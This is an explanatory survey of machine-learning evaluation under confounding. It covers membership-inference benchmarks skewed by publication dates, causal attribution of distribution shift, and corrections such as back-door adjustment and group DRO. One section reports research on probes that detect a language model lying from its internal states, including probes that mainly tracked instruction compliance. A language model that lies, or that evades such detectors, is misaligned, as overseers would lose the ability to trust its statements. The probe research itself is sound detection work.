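| Test set | Measure | Published method | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books (BookMIA) | Ranking score (chance is 0.5) | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific papers, all earlier ones against one month | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
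| Scientific papers, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the third test set, the blind method only checked whether a paper cited anything from 2022 or later. For the fourth, the difference between the methods is negligible, but papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were still about 25 times as likely as those from just a month earlier to contain either "GPT-4" or a term linked to a conference deadline.

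Matching publication dates may not be enough. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined a set of old books in which members and non-members had similar publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. A classifier using only word counts still scored 0.997 at telling the two groups apart, because Project Gutenberg, which put the books online, had changed its standard wording over time. The relevant date was when each book went online. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of each book, the score was still 0.889.

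Blind methods show that a test set can't separate memory from date, but they don't show that the published methods relied on date. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence of this reliance. It varied the gap in time between members and non-members, and existing methods scored higher as the gap widened.

### Tests without the date

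The cleanest solution is to choose non-members at random before training. The makers of the Pile, a public collection of text, set aside such a sample. Meeus and colleagues found that their word-count classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on it, close to chance. The published membership methods also did little better than chance on a version of the sample that excluded computer code and some overlapping texts.

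Duan and colleagues give two possible reasons for such low scores. Training on a huge dataset may leave little trace of any one text, or the members and non-members may be too similar for the distinction to be meaningful. For Wikipedia articles in the Pile, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in non-members also appeared in the training data, and for code the figure was 76.9%. But removing non-members with a lot of overlap leaves only unusual ones. After strict removal, Meeus and colleagues' classifier scored up to 0.86 without querying a language model.

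Other researchers have held the period fixed. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) uses images from the same period and type of source for both members and non-members. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) uses only news articles from August 2017 and has a language model rewrite some of them to make non-members. This removes the difference in dates, but a detector might learn to recognise rewritten text instead.

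For *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) set aside random non-members and then trained their own models on about 2.5 million examples. Blind methods averaged 0.52 to 0.53, and the best of 12 membership methods averaged 0.529. With only 250 members and 250 non-members per task, chance alone could move a single score by about 0.05.

Membership could be detected when the training set was small. One method averaged 0.80 after training on 10,000 examples but 0.50 after 100,000. Comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second model raised the 0.50 to about 0.73. Zhang and colleagues also showed how a mismatch between groups can inflate results. They tested a method on general questions and programming tasks, and it separated them with a score of 0.908 even though neither group was in the training data.

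Researchers still use tests with mismatched dates. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) evaluates a new method on WikiMIA and BookMIA, among other sets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) also uses WikiMIA and a newer version of it. It acknowledges the problem but uses them because few other tests work for models with secret training data. The choice of dates can change which method looks best. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) replaced the non-members in a test of code models with code from late 2025 or from 2026, and the scores and the ranking of the methods changed.

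### Lie detectors that read internal states

Researchers also train classifiers, called probes, to detect from a language model's internal states whether it is lying. In the training examples, truth may correlate with something else, such as obeying the user's instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests this with three datasets, each varying one suspected confounder: how likely a statement is, what the model's assumed persona believes, and whether the model is complying with its instructions.

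Several earlier probes did well on the first two datasets, but all except one scored below chance on the third. This suggests they were partly detecting compliance. A new probe, trained on examples that included conflicts with instructions, ranked every example correctly in all three datasets. Because its training resembled the compliance test, this result is weaker evidence about how the probe would handle confounders nobody has thought of. On one newer model, an earlier probe was also nearly perfect on all three datasets, but it scored only 0.171 on a separate test in which the model played a persona with false beliefs.

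## Detecting a confounded shift and finding its cause

What a hospital can learn about a confounded shift depends on what it records. It always has the scans its model receives, it may know where each scan came from, and it often learns the correct diagnoses (the labels) only weeks later. The scans alone are often enough to detect a change, but finding out whether the change has made the model worse, and why, requires labels or assumptions.

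### Tests on unlabelled inputs

The simplest test compares how common each feature is in the old and the new data. It can miss a change in how two features are related, such as the disease sign S and the scanner's mark M in the earlier example. A test of how often S and M agree would catch that shift easily, because agreement fell from 68% of scans to 32%, and with 100 new scans the standard error is only about 5 points. Detecting a smaller shift takes more data. If b, which sets the link between hospital and disease, fell only from 0.9 to 0.8, agreement would fall to 63.5%, and we would need about 430 new scans for this drop to be twice its standard error.

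Testing every pair of features becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, so tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 25,000 false alarms on unchanged data. A stricter threshold prevents most of these but makes small shifts harder to detect. Pairwise tests can also miss a change that appears only in combinations of three or more features.

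Another option is to train a classifier to tell old data from new, which tests all the features together. It needs no labels except the period each input came from. If the two periods supply equal numbers of examples, accuracy reliably above 50% on held-out examples means that P(X) has changed. In the S and M example, the best such classifier guesses "old" whenever the features agree and is right 68% of the time. A logistic regression that only adds up the separate effects of S and M would stay at 50%, so the classifier must be able to use combinations of features. The classifier will also detect harmless changes, such as a new image format.

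If each scan's hospital is recorded, testing single features within each hospital is enough to detect the shift. The share of scans with the sign S falls from 70% to 30% at the first hospital and rises from 30% to 70% at the second. These changes cancel out in the pooled data.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

None of these tests can show whether the model has got worse. Suppose S and M now agree in 32% of scans. In one world, the link between hospital and disease has reversed, as before. In another, that link is unchanged, but new software displays the scans differently, so that S now appears mostly in healthy patients:

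| | Link reversed | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| S matches the label | 75% | 25% |
| M matches the label | 14% | 86% |
| S and M agree | 32% | 32% |
| P(Y=1) when S = 1 and M = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The second world is the first with every label swapped, so each combination of S and M is as common in one as in the other. A model that follows M is right 14% of the time in one world and 86% in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data could show which world it is in. Recording the hospital wouldn't help, because S appears in 30% of the first hospital's scans in both worlds. The labels could also swap without any change in the inputs, so a drift test that finds no change in the inputs doesn't prove that the model still works.

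We can rule out the second world if we assume that P(X|Y,Z) is fixed, which means S can't have changed its meaning. The share of scans where S and M agree is then 0.275 + 0.45b, so 32% agreement implies that b is 0.1. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, note that an earlier method for estimating performance without labels also needs a restrictive assumption. It requires that the distribution of the other features, given the label and the shifted features, has not changed.

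A few labels would also be enough to distinguish the two worlds. Out of ten labelled scans, a model that follows M would classify about one correctly in the first world and about nine in the second.

### Accuracy by subgroup

Once labels arrive, tracking accuracy at each hospital only confirms the problem in the S and M example, because the accuracy of following M falls from 86% to 14% at both.

Accuracy by cell is more informative. Following M is 95% accurate in the two cells where the label matches the hospital (Y = Z) and 5% accurate in the other two, both before and after the shift. Only the cells' shares change, with the first two falling from 90% of scans to 10%. A confounding shift with a fixed P(X|Y,Z) would produce this pattern of stable accuracy within cells and changed shares. If accuracy within the cells had fallen, something else would have changed, such as the scanners.

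Measuring accuracy in each cell requires labels, a recorded confounder and enough examples per cell. A sample of 500 labelled scans from before the shift would contain only about 25 from each rare cell, so the standard error of the accuracy in those cells could be as high as 10 percentage points.

Analysts can also use labels to check whether each feature still has the same relation to the label, but Lyu and colleagues warn that checking correlated features one at a time can be misleading. For example, if the effect of age on a disease changes, the relation between grey hair and the disease changes too, even if hair colour provides no information beyond age.

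### Splitting the loss between inputs and labels

A model can lose accuracy because it receives harder inputs or because the same inputs now call for different predictions. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure how much each contributes. The difficulty is that old and new labels are comparable only for inputs that occur in both periods. They therefore define a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

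s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

where p and q are the old and new distributions of the inputs. A classifier that tells old data from new provides the weights. Each old example counts in proportion to the probability that it is new, and each new example in proportion to the probability that it is old.

The method then goes from the old error to the new one in three steps. For a model that follows M, they are:

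| Step | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| From old inputs to shared inputs, with old labels | 14% | 19% |
| From old labels to new labels, on shared inputs | 19% | 81% |
| From shared inputs to new inputs, with new labels | 81% | 86% |

Of the 72 points lost, 62 come from the change in P(Y|X) and 10 from the change in P(X).

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, and deliberately left out education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of this loss to a change in P(Y|X), and when they added education and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A large P(Y|X) term can therefore indicate a missing variable, but it doesn't identify which one, and in this case the researchers already knew.

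The two terms for inputs suggest different remedies. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost accuracy on the general population mainly in the third step, on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Collecting data on all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first step was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

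### Splitting the loss between causal mechanisms

In the S and M example, the only thing that changed was P(Y|Z), but the method above splits the loss between P(X) and P(Y|X). A causal graph makes it possible to trace the loss to its source. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, write the joint distribution as a product of causal mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes (its parents in the graph):

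P(X1, …, Xn) = Π P(Xj | parents of Xj)

For the two hospitals, this is P(Z) P(Y|Z) P(S|Y) P(M|Z). Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

Budhathoki and colleagues measure change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new data, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. The divergence of the joint distribution is the sum of the divergences of the mechanisms. When b goes from 0.9 to 0.1, P(Y|Z) contributes 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 and the other three mechanisms contribute zero.

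But the size of a change isn't the harm it does to a model. The divergence would still be 1.76 for a model that uses only S, whose accuracy stays at 75%. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, therefore divide up the loss in performance instead. They take any set of mechanisms, suppose that only those have changed, and calculate how much worse the model would do. No real data come from such a half-changed world, so they reweight the training examples by

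Π P_new(xj | parents) / P_old(xj | parents)

with one ratio for each mechanism in the set. Classifiers that tell old data from new provide estimates of these ratios. The weights are finite only if everything that can occur under the new mechanisms could also occur under the old ones.

The harm from one mechanism can depend on which others have already changed. Suppose that the link between hospital and disease disappears (b falls from 0.9 to 0.5) and that M, after a change of scanners, matches the hospital only 80% of the time instead of 95%:

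| What has changed | Accuracy of following M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% |
| Link only | 50% |
| Mark only | 74% |
| Both | 50% |

If the link changes first, it accounts for 36 points of the loss and the mark for none. If the mark changes first, it accounts for 12 points and the link for 24. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players, averages each change's share over all possible orders. It assigns (36 + 24)/2 = 30 points to the link and (12 + 0)/2 = 6 to the mark, which add up to the full loss of 36.

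A Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that a mechanism had no effect. If b fell to 0.1 instead, making the mark less reliable would lower accuracy by 12 points before the change in b but raise accuracy by 12 points after it, because a model that follows a misleading mark does better when the mark is noisier. The two effects would average to a Shapley value of zero.

### Case studies of attribution

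Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known cause. A recorded confounder influenced both the label and two of the three features, and the model could infer the confounder from those features. When only the link between confounder and label changed, the method correctly attributed the entire change in accuracy to that link. It did the same when a feature that the model hardly used also changed. They also changed one to six mechanisms at random in generated images of faces. The method's highest-ranked mechanisms matched the true ones with an average accuracy of 72% to 100%, depending on how many had changed.

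They also trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to hospitals in the South, where they had data on only 250 patients. To create a known shift, they removed many older patients from the Midwestern data. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained, the rise shrank by 36.6%. This supports the attribution to age, although the extra data might have helped for other reasons. Nobody knows what caused the other 70% of the rise.

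In the last case study, models had to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. The method attributed most of the drop in performance between hospitals to a change in P(X) rather than P(Y|X). The graph went directly from image to label, so these were the only two candidates, and the method could not have identified a link between hospital and disease as the cause.

### When the graph is wrong

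The method assumes that the causal graph is known and every variable in it is recorded. These are strong requirements, because observational data generally can't determine the direction of every arrow. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the same rise in error could come from a change in P(Y) if the label causes the feature, or from a change in P(X) if the feature causes the label.

When the graph is wrong, the method typically divides the effect of one cause among several. If an analyst left out the hospital and drew arrows from S and M to Y, the Shapley values would be 10 points for P(S,M) and 62 for P(Y|S,M), the same split as with the method of Cai and colleagues. With the correct graph, the method would attribute all 72 points to P(Y|Z). Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated regression in which only P(Y|X) had changed. When they reversed the arrow between X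 and Y, the method attributed part of the change to P(Y) and part to P(X|Y).

The method did worse when it ignored the graph and treated each variable's own distribution as a candidate cause. On coloured digits, where the link between colour and label had changed, this version never attributed anything to colour, because the overall frequency of each colour had stayed the same. Conditioning each variable on all the others gave noisy results on the artificial data, but the right variable usually received the largest share.

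### Finding the features whose meaning has changed

SGShift, the method that Lyu and colleagues introduce, needs no causal graph. It keeps the old model fixed and uses labelled new data to learn a correction that involves as few features as possible. For a model h that outputs log odds, the corrected prediction is

h(X) + δ1x1 + … + δpxp

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ|δj|, which sets most of the δs to exactly zero. The features with non-zero δs are those whose relation to the label seems to have changed.

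Correlated features can produce false discoveries. SGShift-K, a version of SGShift, addresses this by adding an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other features but no further information about the label. SGShift-K selects a feature only if it is clearly more useful than its knockoff.

To test the method, Lyu and colleagues took three sets of health records and simulated changes in known features. The table shows how well each method ranked the changed features above the others, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the averages for the three datasets, with the old model either of the same type as the model that generated the labels or of a different type:

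| Method | Few features changed | Over 60% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier or simpler methods | 0.64–0.83 | 0.52–0.86 |
| SGShift | 0.79–0.92 | 0.71–0.89 |
| SGShift-K | 0.86–0.99 | 0.82–0.95 |

On one of the datasets, SGShift-K found over half of the changed features using 100 labelled new examples, with a false-positive rate of 5%. With 500 examples, it found over 85%.

Real shifts also seem to need few corrections. In 87 cases where an income-prediction model did worse in another US state, correcting fewer than half of the features was always enough to recover the target performance, and many cases needed fewer than 5%. Lyu and colleagues treat this as evidence about which corrections work, not as proof that few relations changed. In data on COVID-19 hospital admissions from before and after the Omicron variant, the top-ranked feature was respiratory failure, which had become a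 weaker sign that a patient would be admitted. This fits medical evidence that Omicron affected the lungs less severely.

In the S and M example, SGShift would correct only M, because S makes the same contribution to the log odds before and after the shift. The hospital would learn from this which feature to distrust, but not why, because the correction would be identical if the scanners' marks had been swapped between the hospitals while b stayed at 0.9. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) proposes checking attributions to features by shifting the suspected features back and seeing whether performance recovers.

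The four methods therefore need different things and answer different questions:

| Method | What it needs | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | The model and labelled data from both periods | Loss due to P(X) and to P(Y\|X) |
| Budhathoki and colleagues | A causal graph and data on all its variables from both periods | How much each mechanism changed |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same, plus the model | Loss due to each mechanism |
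| SGShift | The old model and labelled new data | Features whose relation to the label changed |

### Testing for an unrecorded confounder

These methods can't attribute anything to an unrecorded variable. Researchers in causal inference have developed tests for whether such a variable exists, usually one that influences both a treatment and its outcome. For a predictive model, the treatment can be any feature and the outcome can be the label.

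*Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) uses differences between environments, such as hospitals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug has no effect and that nobody recorded which patients were severely ill. The drug goes to 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of others, and 50% of severely ill patients die, compared with 10% of others. In half of the hospitals, 90% of patients are severely ill, and in the other half 10% are.

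Suppose we pick two patients from the same hospital, and the first received the drug. The first patient's risk of death is 46% if the second also received it and 36% if the second did not. The second patient's treatment can't affect the first patient, but it is evidence of how many severe patients the hospital has. If there were no unrecorded confounder and the test's other assumptions held, the two risks would be equal. When there are recorded confounders, the test accounts for them before comparing patients.

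The main assumption is that the mechanisms vary independently between environments. If hospitals that used the drug more often also had better nursing, the test could indicate a confounder where none exists. The environments must also share one causal graph but differ in either how patients receive the treatment or how the confounder is distributed.

In simulations without a confounder, the false-alarm rate stayed at the intended 5%, even when the outcome mechanism differed between environments. A simpler test, which checks whether the outcome depends on the environment once the treatment is known, produced more false alarms as those differences grew. Karlsson and Krijthe detected confounding more often when it was stronger and when there were more environments, and less often when they had to account for more recorded confounders. The number of environments matters because each round of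 the test uses only one pair of patients from each environment. This seriously limits monitoring over time, because a year of monthly data provides only 12 environments, and consecutive months are not independent.

A later paper by Karlsson and Krijthe, *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), fits one model of the treatment and one of the outcome in each environment, then tests whether the two models' coefficients vary together. This avoids comparing patients with the same recorded characteristics, which becomes harder as the number of characteristics grows. But a positive result means only that some assumption has failed. The cause could be an unrecorded confounder, dependent mechanisms or a badly specified model.

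In *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs only one environment. They predict the outcome from the treatment and recorded variables with two flexible regressions, one of which gives more weight to examples with extreme values. They claim that, with unlimited data, the two regressions have the same coefficients if and only if there is no unrecorded confounder. This claim fails for regressions that can represent the true average outcome for every input, because that average is the best prediction under either weighting, with or without a confounder. The test can therefore detect confounding only when the confounder makes the average outcome too complex for the chosen regression, and a complex relation without any confounder could also make the coefficients differ.

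## Correcting for a confounder that was recorded

Developers often know the confounder for their training examples but not for the inputs the model receives after deployment. For example, Landeiro and Culotta inferred the gender of thousands of Twitter users from their first names, but they wanted a classifier that needed only the tweets. Several methods use the confounder Z during training but predict from the input X alone.

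### Balancing the cells

Balancing removes the link between label and confounder from the training data. Tan and colleagues express it as a weight for each example, which depends only on the example's cell:

w(y,z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y,z)

The numerator is how common the cell would be if label and confounder were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the example with the disease sign S and the scanner's mark M, at b = 0.9, the two common cells each contain 45% of the scans and the two rare cells each contain 5%. Under independence, each cell would contain 25%. Scans in the common cells therefore get a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, and scans in the rare cells get 0.25/0.05 = 5.

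The weighted data look like data from b = 0.5, where each hospital has as many ill patients as healthy ones. M then carries no information about the disease, so a model trained on these data uses only S and is 75% accurate whatever b is later.

There are three ways to balance a set of 1,000 such scans. Subsampling discards scans at random until every cell is as small as the smallest, which leaves only 200. Upsampling repeats scans from the rare cells until every cell is as large as the largest, which gives 1,800 scans, 800 of them repeats. Weighting keeps the original 1,000 and multiplies the loss on each by its weight. The weighted scans are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

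Weighting wastes less data than subsampling. But Sagawa and colleagues found that weighting can stop working in networks large enough to fit every training example, while subsampling still helps.

Equal cells and the weight formula give the same mix here only because half of the patients are ill and half of the scans come from each hospital. If 10% of patients were ill, the formula would keep that rate, but making the cells equal would raise it to 50%. The model would then overestimate everyone's risk unless somebody corrected its predictions.

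Balancing fails if a cell is empty, because there are no examples to repeat or give more weight. It also assumes that P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed. Even then, the model may use the confounder to some extent. If the disease sign were clearer on one hospital's scanner, for example, a model trained on balanced data would rely on S more or less depending on M.

### Back-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment keeps the training data as they are and changes how the model makes its predictions. The formula comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, and Landeiro and Culotta adapted it to text classifiers. It has three steps:

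1. Fit a model of P(y|x,z), with the confounder as an extra feature.
2. Count how common each value of the confounder is in the training data, which gives P(z).
3. For a new input, make one prediction for each possible value of z and average them: score(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z).

This score is not the ordinary probability of the label given the input, which is

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z|x)

The 2018 article writes the adjusted score as P(y|x), but the two are not equal, as Landeiro and Culotta had stated explicitly in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016).

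An ordinary model uses P(z|x) to infer the confounder z from its traces in the input x. Back-door adjustment is robust because it replaces P(z|x) with P(z), which is the same for every input, so the traces can no longer affect the prediction in this way.

In the S and M example at b = 0.9, the model of P(y|x,z) does not depend on M, because the mark gives no further information about disease once the hospital is known. At the first hospital, the odds of disease are 9 to 1 before the scan is read. The sign S = 1 multiplies them by 3, to 27 to 1, which is a probability of 0.964. At the second hospital, the same sign raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. Each hospital supplies half of the scans, so the adjusted score is (0.964 + 0.25)/2 = 0.61. For S = 0, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.036, and the adjusted score is 0.39.

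| S | M | Ordinary probability of disease | Back-door score | Probability from balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The adjusted model predicts disease exactly when S = 1, so its accuracy is 0.75 for every b.

However, the score does not equal a patient's risk. Of the patients with the sign, 75% are ill whatever b is, but their score is only 0.61. The stronger the link in the training data, the closer the scores get to 0.5. At b = 0.99, they would be 0.51 and 0.49.

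The usual threshold of 0.5 can also be wrong. Suppose 80% of the training scans came from the first hospital, with the same label rates at each hospital as before. The scores would be 0.82 with the sign and 0.61 without it, so the model would classify every patient as ill. It would still rank patients with the sign above the others, so a higher threshold would solve the problem.

### How strongly to adjust

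Adding the confounder as a feature can change a text classifier a lot, even one with thousands of word features. This happens in Landeiro and Culotta's method because they use logistic regression with a penalty on squared coefficients. If gender predicts the label in the training data, all the words that women or men prefer share some of that predictive power. When gender is added as a feature, these words become largely redundant, so the penalty shrinks their coefficients.

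Other researchers had described this effect, called undertraining, as a fault. One early self-driving system relied so heavily on a ditch beside the road during training that it drove badly on roads without one. Landeiro and Culotta produce the effect on purpose, so that their model relies on the confounder as the driving system relied on the ditch, and the words associated with the confounder have less influence.

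A number, v, controls the strength of the adjustment. The model receives one feature for each of the confounder's two values. The feature for the example's actual value equals v, and the other equals 0. With v = 10, a coefficient of 0.2 has the same effect on the prediction as a coefficient of 2 with v = 1, but its squared penalty is 100 times smaller. A larger v therefore reduces the penalty for relying on the confounder instead of on the words.

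To choose v without data from the future, Landeiro and Culotta create artificial shifts within the training data. They draw many pairs of smaller datasets, with b ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 in each, then train on one dataset of the pair and test on the other. They choose the v that maximises

(mean F1) − (1/λ) × (standard deviation of F1)

where λ sets how much average performance matters compared with stability. In their Twitter experiment, λ = 1 led to v = 10. A very large λ, which favours average performance, led to v = 5, and a λ close to 0 led to v = 50. Developers who expect a large shift can therefore ask for more stability, but the method can't tell them whether to expect one.

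### Experiments with tweets and film reviews

To measure how well the adjustment works, Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers to predict whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Their 6,000 users were divided equally among the four combinations of city and gender. They varied b from 0.1 to 0.9 in both the training and the test data by choosing which users to include, while keeping the shares of each city and gender fixed. The largest shift, from b = 0.9 to b = 0.1 or the reverse, changes the correlation between city and gender by 1.6.

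They compared back-door adjustment with four alternatives. Two were ordinary logistic regression and subsampling. A third, matching, paired each user with someone of the same gender from the other city and trained the classifier to tell the two apart. The fourth predicted the probability of each cell and then added up the cells for each city. The table shows how each method compared with strong back-door adjustment (v = 10) when the correlation changed by at least 0.6:

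| Method | Accuracy compared with strong adjustment |
|---|---|
| Subsampling | About the same |
| Back-door adjustment with v = 1 | About 15 points lower |
| Ordinary logistic regression | About 20 points lower |
| Matching | About 20 points lower |
| Adding up cells | Up to 30 points lower |

When there was no shift, strong adjustment was at most about 2 points less accurate than the other methods. This is a good trade for anyone who thinks a large shift is reasonably likely. In one setting in the 2016 paper, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%.

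Landeiro and Culotta suggest that adding up cells did badly because the method has to learn more from the same data. But even with unlimited data, we would have no reason to expect it to be robust, because adding up P(y,z|x) over z gives back the ordinary P(y|x). Predicting cells helps only if you reweight them for the new mix before adding them up, as Sun and colleagues did.

When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, ordinary logistic regression gave some weight to words such as "makeup" and "bestie". Strong adjustment for the confounder moved the coefficients of such words close to zero, while place words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight. The adjustment also reduced the number of words that showed Simpson's paradox.

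The second experiment used 50,000 film reviews from IMDb. The label was whether a review was positive, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. The gains were smaller, partly because only about 18% of the films were horror films. Back-door adjustment was again the most robust method. Subsampling scored about 10 points lower than the other methods. Positive reviews of horror films were rare, so making all four cells equal left little training data.

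Across both experiments, Landeiro and Culotta compared strong adjustment with ordinary logistic regression at 32 sizes of shift. Strong adjustment was significantly better at 19, worse at 8 and not clearly different at 5. The losses were small and occurred mainly at small shifts. Naturally occurring shifts in the Canadian Parliament and the US Congress gave broadly similar results.

### When adjustment does harm

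Adjusting for a variable can make predictions worse if the input contains little information about it. Landeiro and Culotta found this when predicting whether Yelp reviews were positive while adjusting for two confounders at once. In one task, the confounders were the business's location (Scotland or Wisconsin) and whether it sold food or drink. Adjustment raised the F1 score by up to 15% compared with logistic regression and never lowered it by more than 2%.

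Another task used the reviewer's gender instead of the location. Adjusting for the type of business still helped, by up to 20%. But when the link between gender and sentiment changed, the adjusted model did slightly worse than logistic regression.

This is probably because men and women wrote similar reviews. A classifier trained to predict a reviewer's gender from the text had an F1 score of only 0.64. Omitted-variable bias is small when the confounder has little association with the features, even if it strongly predicts the label. The adjustment then only adds features that the model can overfit. The reviews were also easy to classify (logistic regression scored 0.95 without a shift), so the model could gain little from indirect evidence.

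Developers can check for this before adjusting by training a classifier to predict the confounder from the input. Landeiro and Culotta suggest using such an estimate to set the adjustment strength separately for each variable, but they did not test the idea.

### Errors in the recorded confounder

Recorded values of a confounder contain mistakes, especially when they are inferred from names or other clues. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, explain why these mistakes weaken back-door adjustment. Random errors make the correlation between the label and the confounder look smaller than it is, which is called attenuation bias. The model then gives too little weight to the recorded confounder and too much to the other features that reflect it.

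In the S and M example, M is redundant if the hospital is recorded correctly. If the record is sometimes wrong, M provides further evidence of the true hospital, so the model uses it. When 6% of the records are wrong, the back-door score is 0.49 for a scan with S = 1 and M = 0, and 0.51 for one with S = 0 and M = 1. The adjusted model then follows M whenever the two features disagree, as the unadjusted model did. Such a low error rate is enough to cause this because M identifies the hospital correctly 95% of the time, which makes it more reliable than a record with 6% errors.

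Balancing tolerates more errors in this example. Weights based on the faulty records remove only part of the link between disease and hospital, but they still make S the better predictor as long as fewer than about 13% of the records are wrong.

In real text, the decline was more gradual. Landeiro and Culotta deliberately mislabeled the gender of some Twitter users and tested the classifier on data where gender and city were only weakly related. With correct gender labels, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85, and the gain shrank as they added errors. The standard deviation of the F1 score across different shifts rose from 0.028 with no errors to 0.052 with 10% errors and 0.062 with 20%.

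They tried two repairs for the case where a second classifier predicts the confounder. One discards training examples with uncertain predictions. It helped only slightly, and a confidence threshold of 90% removed about half of the examples. The other, called correlation matching, first estimates the true correlation from the observed one, r′:

r = r′ × √(1 + V_e/V_z)

Here V_e is the variance of the errors in the predicted confounder, and V_z is the variance of the confounder. The method then changes some predicted values until their correlation with the label is close to r, with priority given to values to which the second classifier assigns a high probability.

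When the gender classifier was wrong about 20% of the time, adjustment based on its raw predictions was hardly better than logistic regression. Correlation matching raised the F1 score by 10 to 15 points under the largest shifts and did about as well as using the true genders. But when the gender classifier was little better than guessing, correlation matching was less stable than using the raw predictions. In a harder task, predicting who smokes, correlation matching and adjustment with the true genders both lost about 5 points when there was no shift.

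### The direction of the shift

Whether adjustment helps also depends on which way the link changes. Ding and colleagues tested this with the clinical notes from two sources, using 1,287 combinations of label rates and source shares. In the training data, 50% of the notes from the University of Washington mentioned drug abuse, compared with 20% of the intensive-care notes. Adjustment improved the model when the intensive-care notes' share of the positive cases rose. When that share fell, the adjusted model did worse than the unadjusted one by 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

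The theory predicts this, though Ding and colleagues say it raises questions about where the method applies. A change in the second direction strengthens the original link, so a model that relies on the source benefits. In the S and M example, the accuracy of following M rises from 86% to 95% as b goes from 0.9 to 1. Adjustment protects against a link that weakens or reverses, but developers with good reason to expect a stronger link would do better without adjustment.

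The experiments also supported a moderate adjustment, v = 10. Average results were similar with v = 1 and v = 100, but varied more between repeated runs.

### Group robust optimisation and last-layer retraining

Back-door adjustment suits simple classifiers with fixed features. For neural networks, developers more often change the training objective or retrain part of the network.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss in the group where the model does worst, instead of the average loss over all examples:

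minimise over models: the maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

The algorithm gives each group a weight. After every training step, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, so they count more in the next step. This can fail when a large network fits the training data perfectly, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Tan and colleagues report that earlier work got good results on the worst group only with strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the data so closely.

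The model that group DRO selects depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the four cells in the S and M example, group DRO selects a model that follows S, which is 75% accurate in every cell, over one that follows M, which is only 5% accurate in the rare cells. If the groups are the two hospitals, group DRO selects the model that follows M because it is more accurate at both, even though the hospital is the confounder.

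In last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, developers train the whole network as usual, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small balanced dataset. This can work because an ordinary network often learns the real signal as well as the trace. The fault may be mostly in the last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction and gives the trace too much weight. The method needs few examples from the rare cells, but it can't recover a signal that the network never learned.

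### A comparison of remedies

Tan and colleagues compared these methods with many others in 2026. They trained a language model called BERT on the three text collections described earlier, where the confounder was the source, and on three more, where it was sex, race or genre. As before, the test data reversed the link between label and confounder in the training data. For each method, they tried 16 combinations of settings on every collection and repeated the best one five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the shift, averaged over three collections:

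| Method | Source as confounder | Sex, race or genre as confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Upsampling | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Subsampling | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| LISA | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Group DRO | 0.57 | 0.38 |
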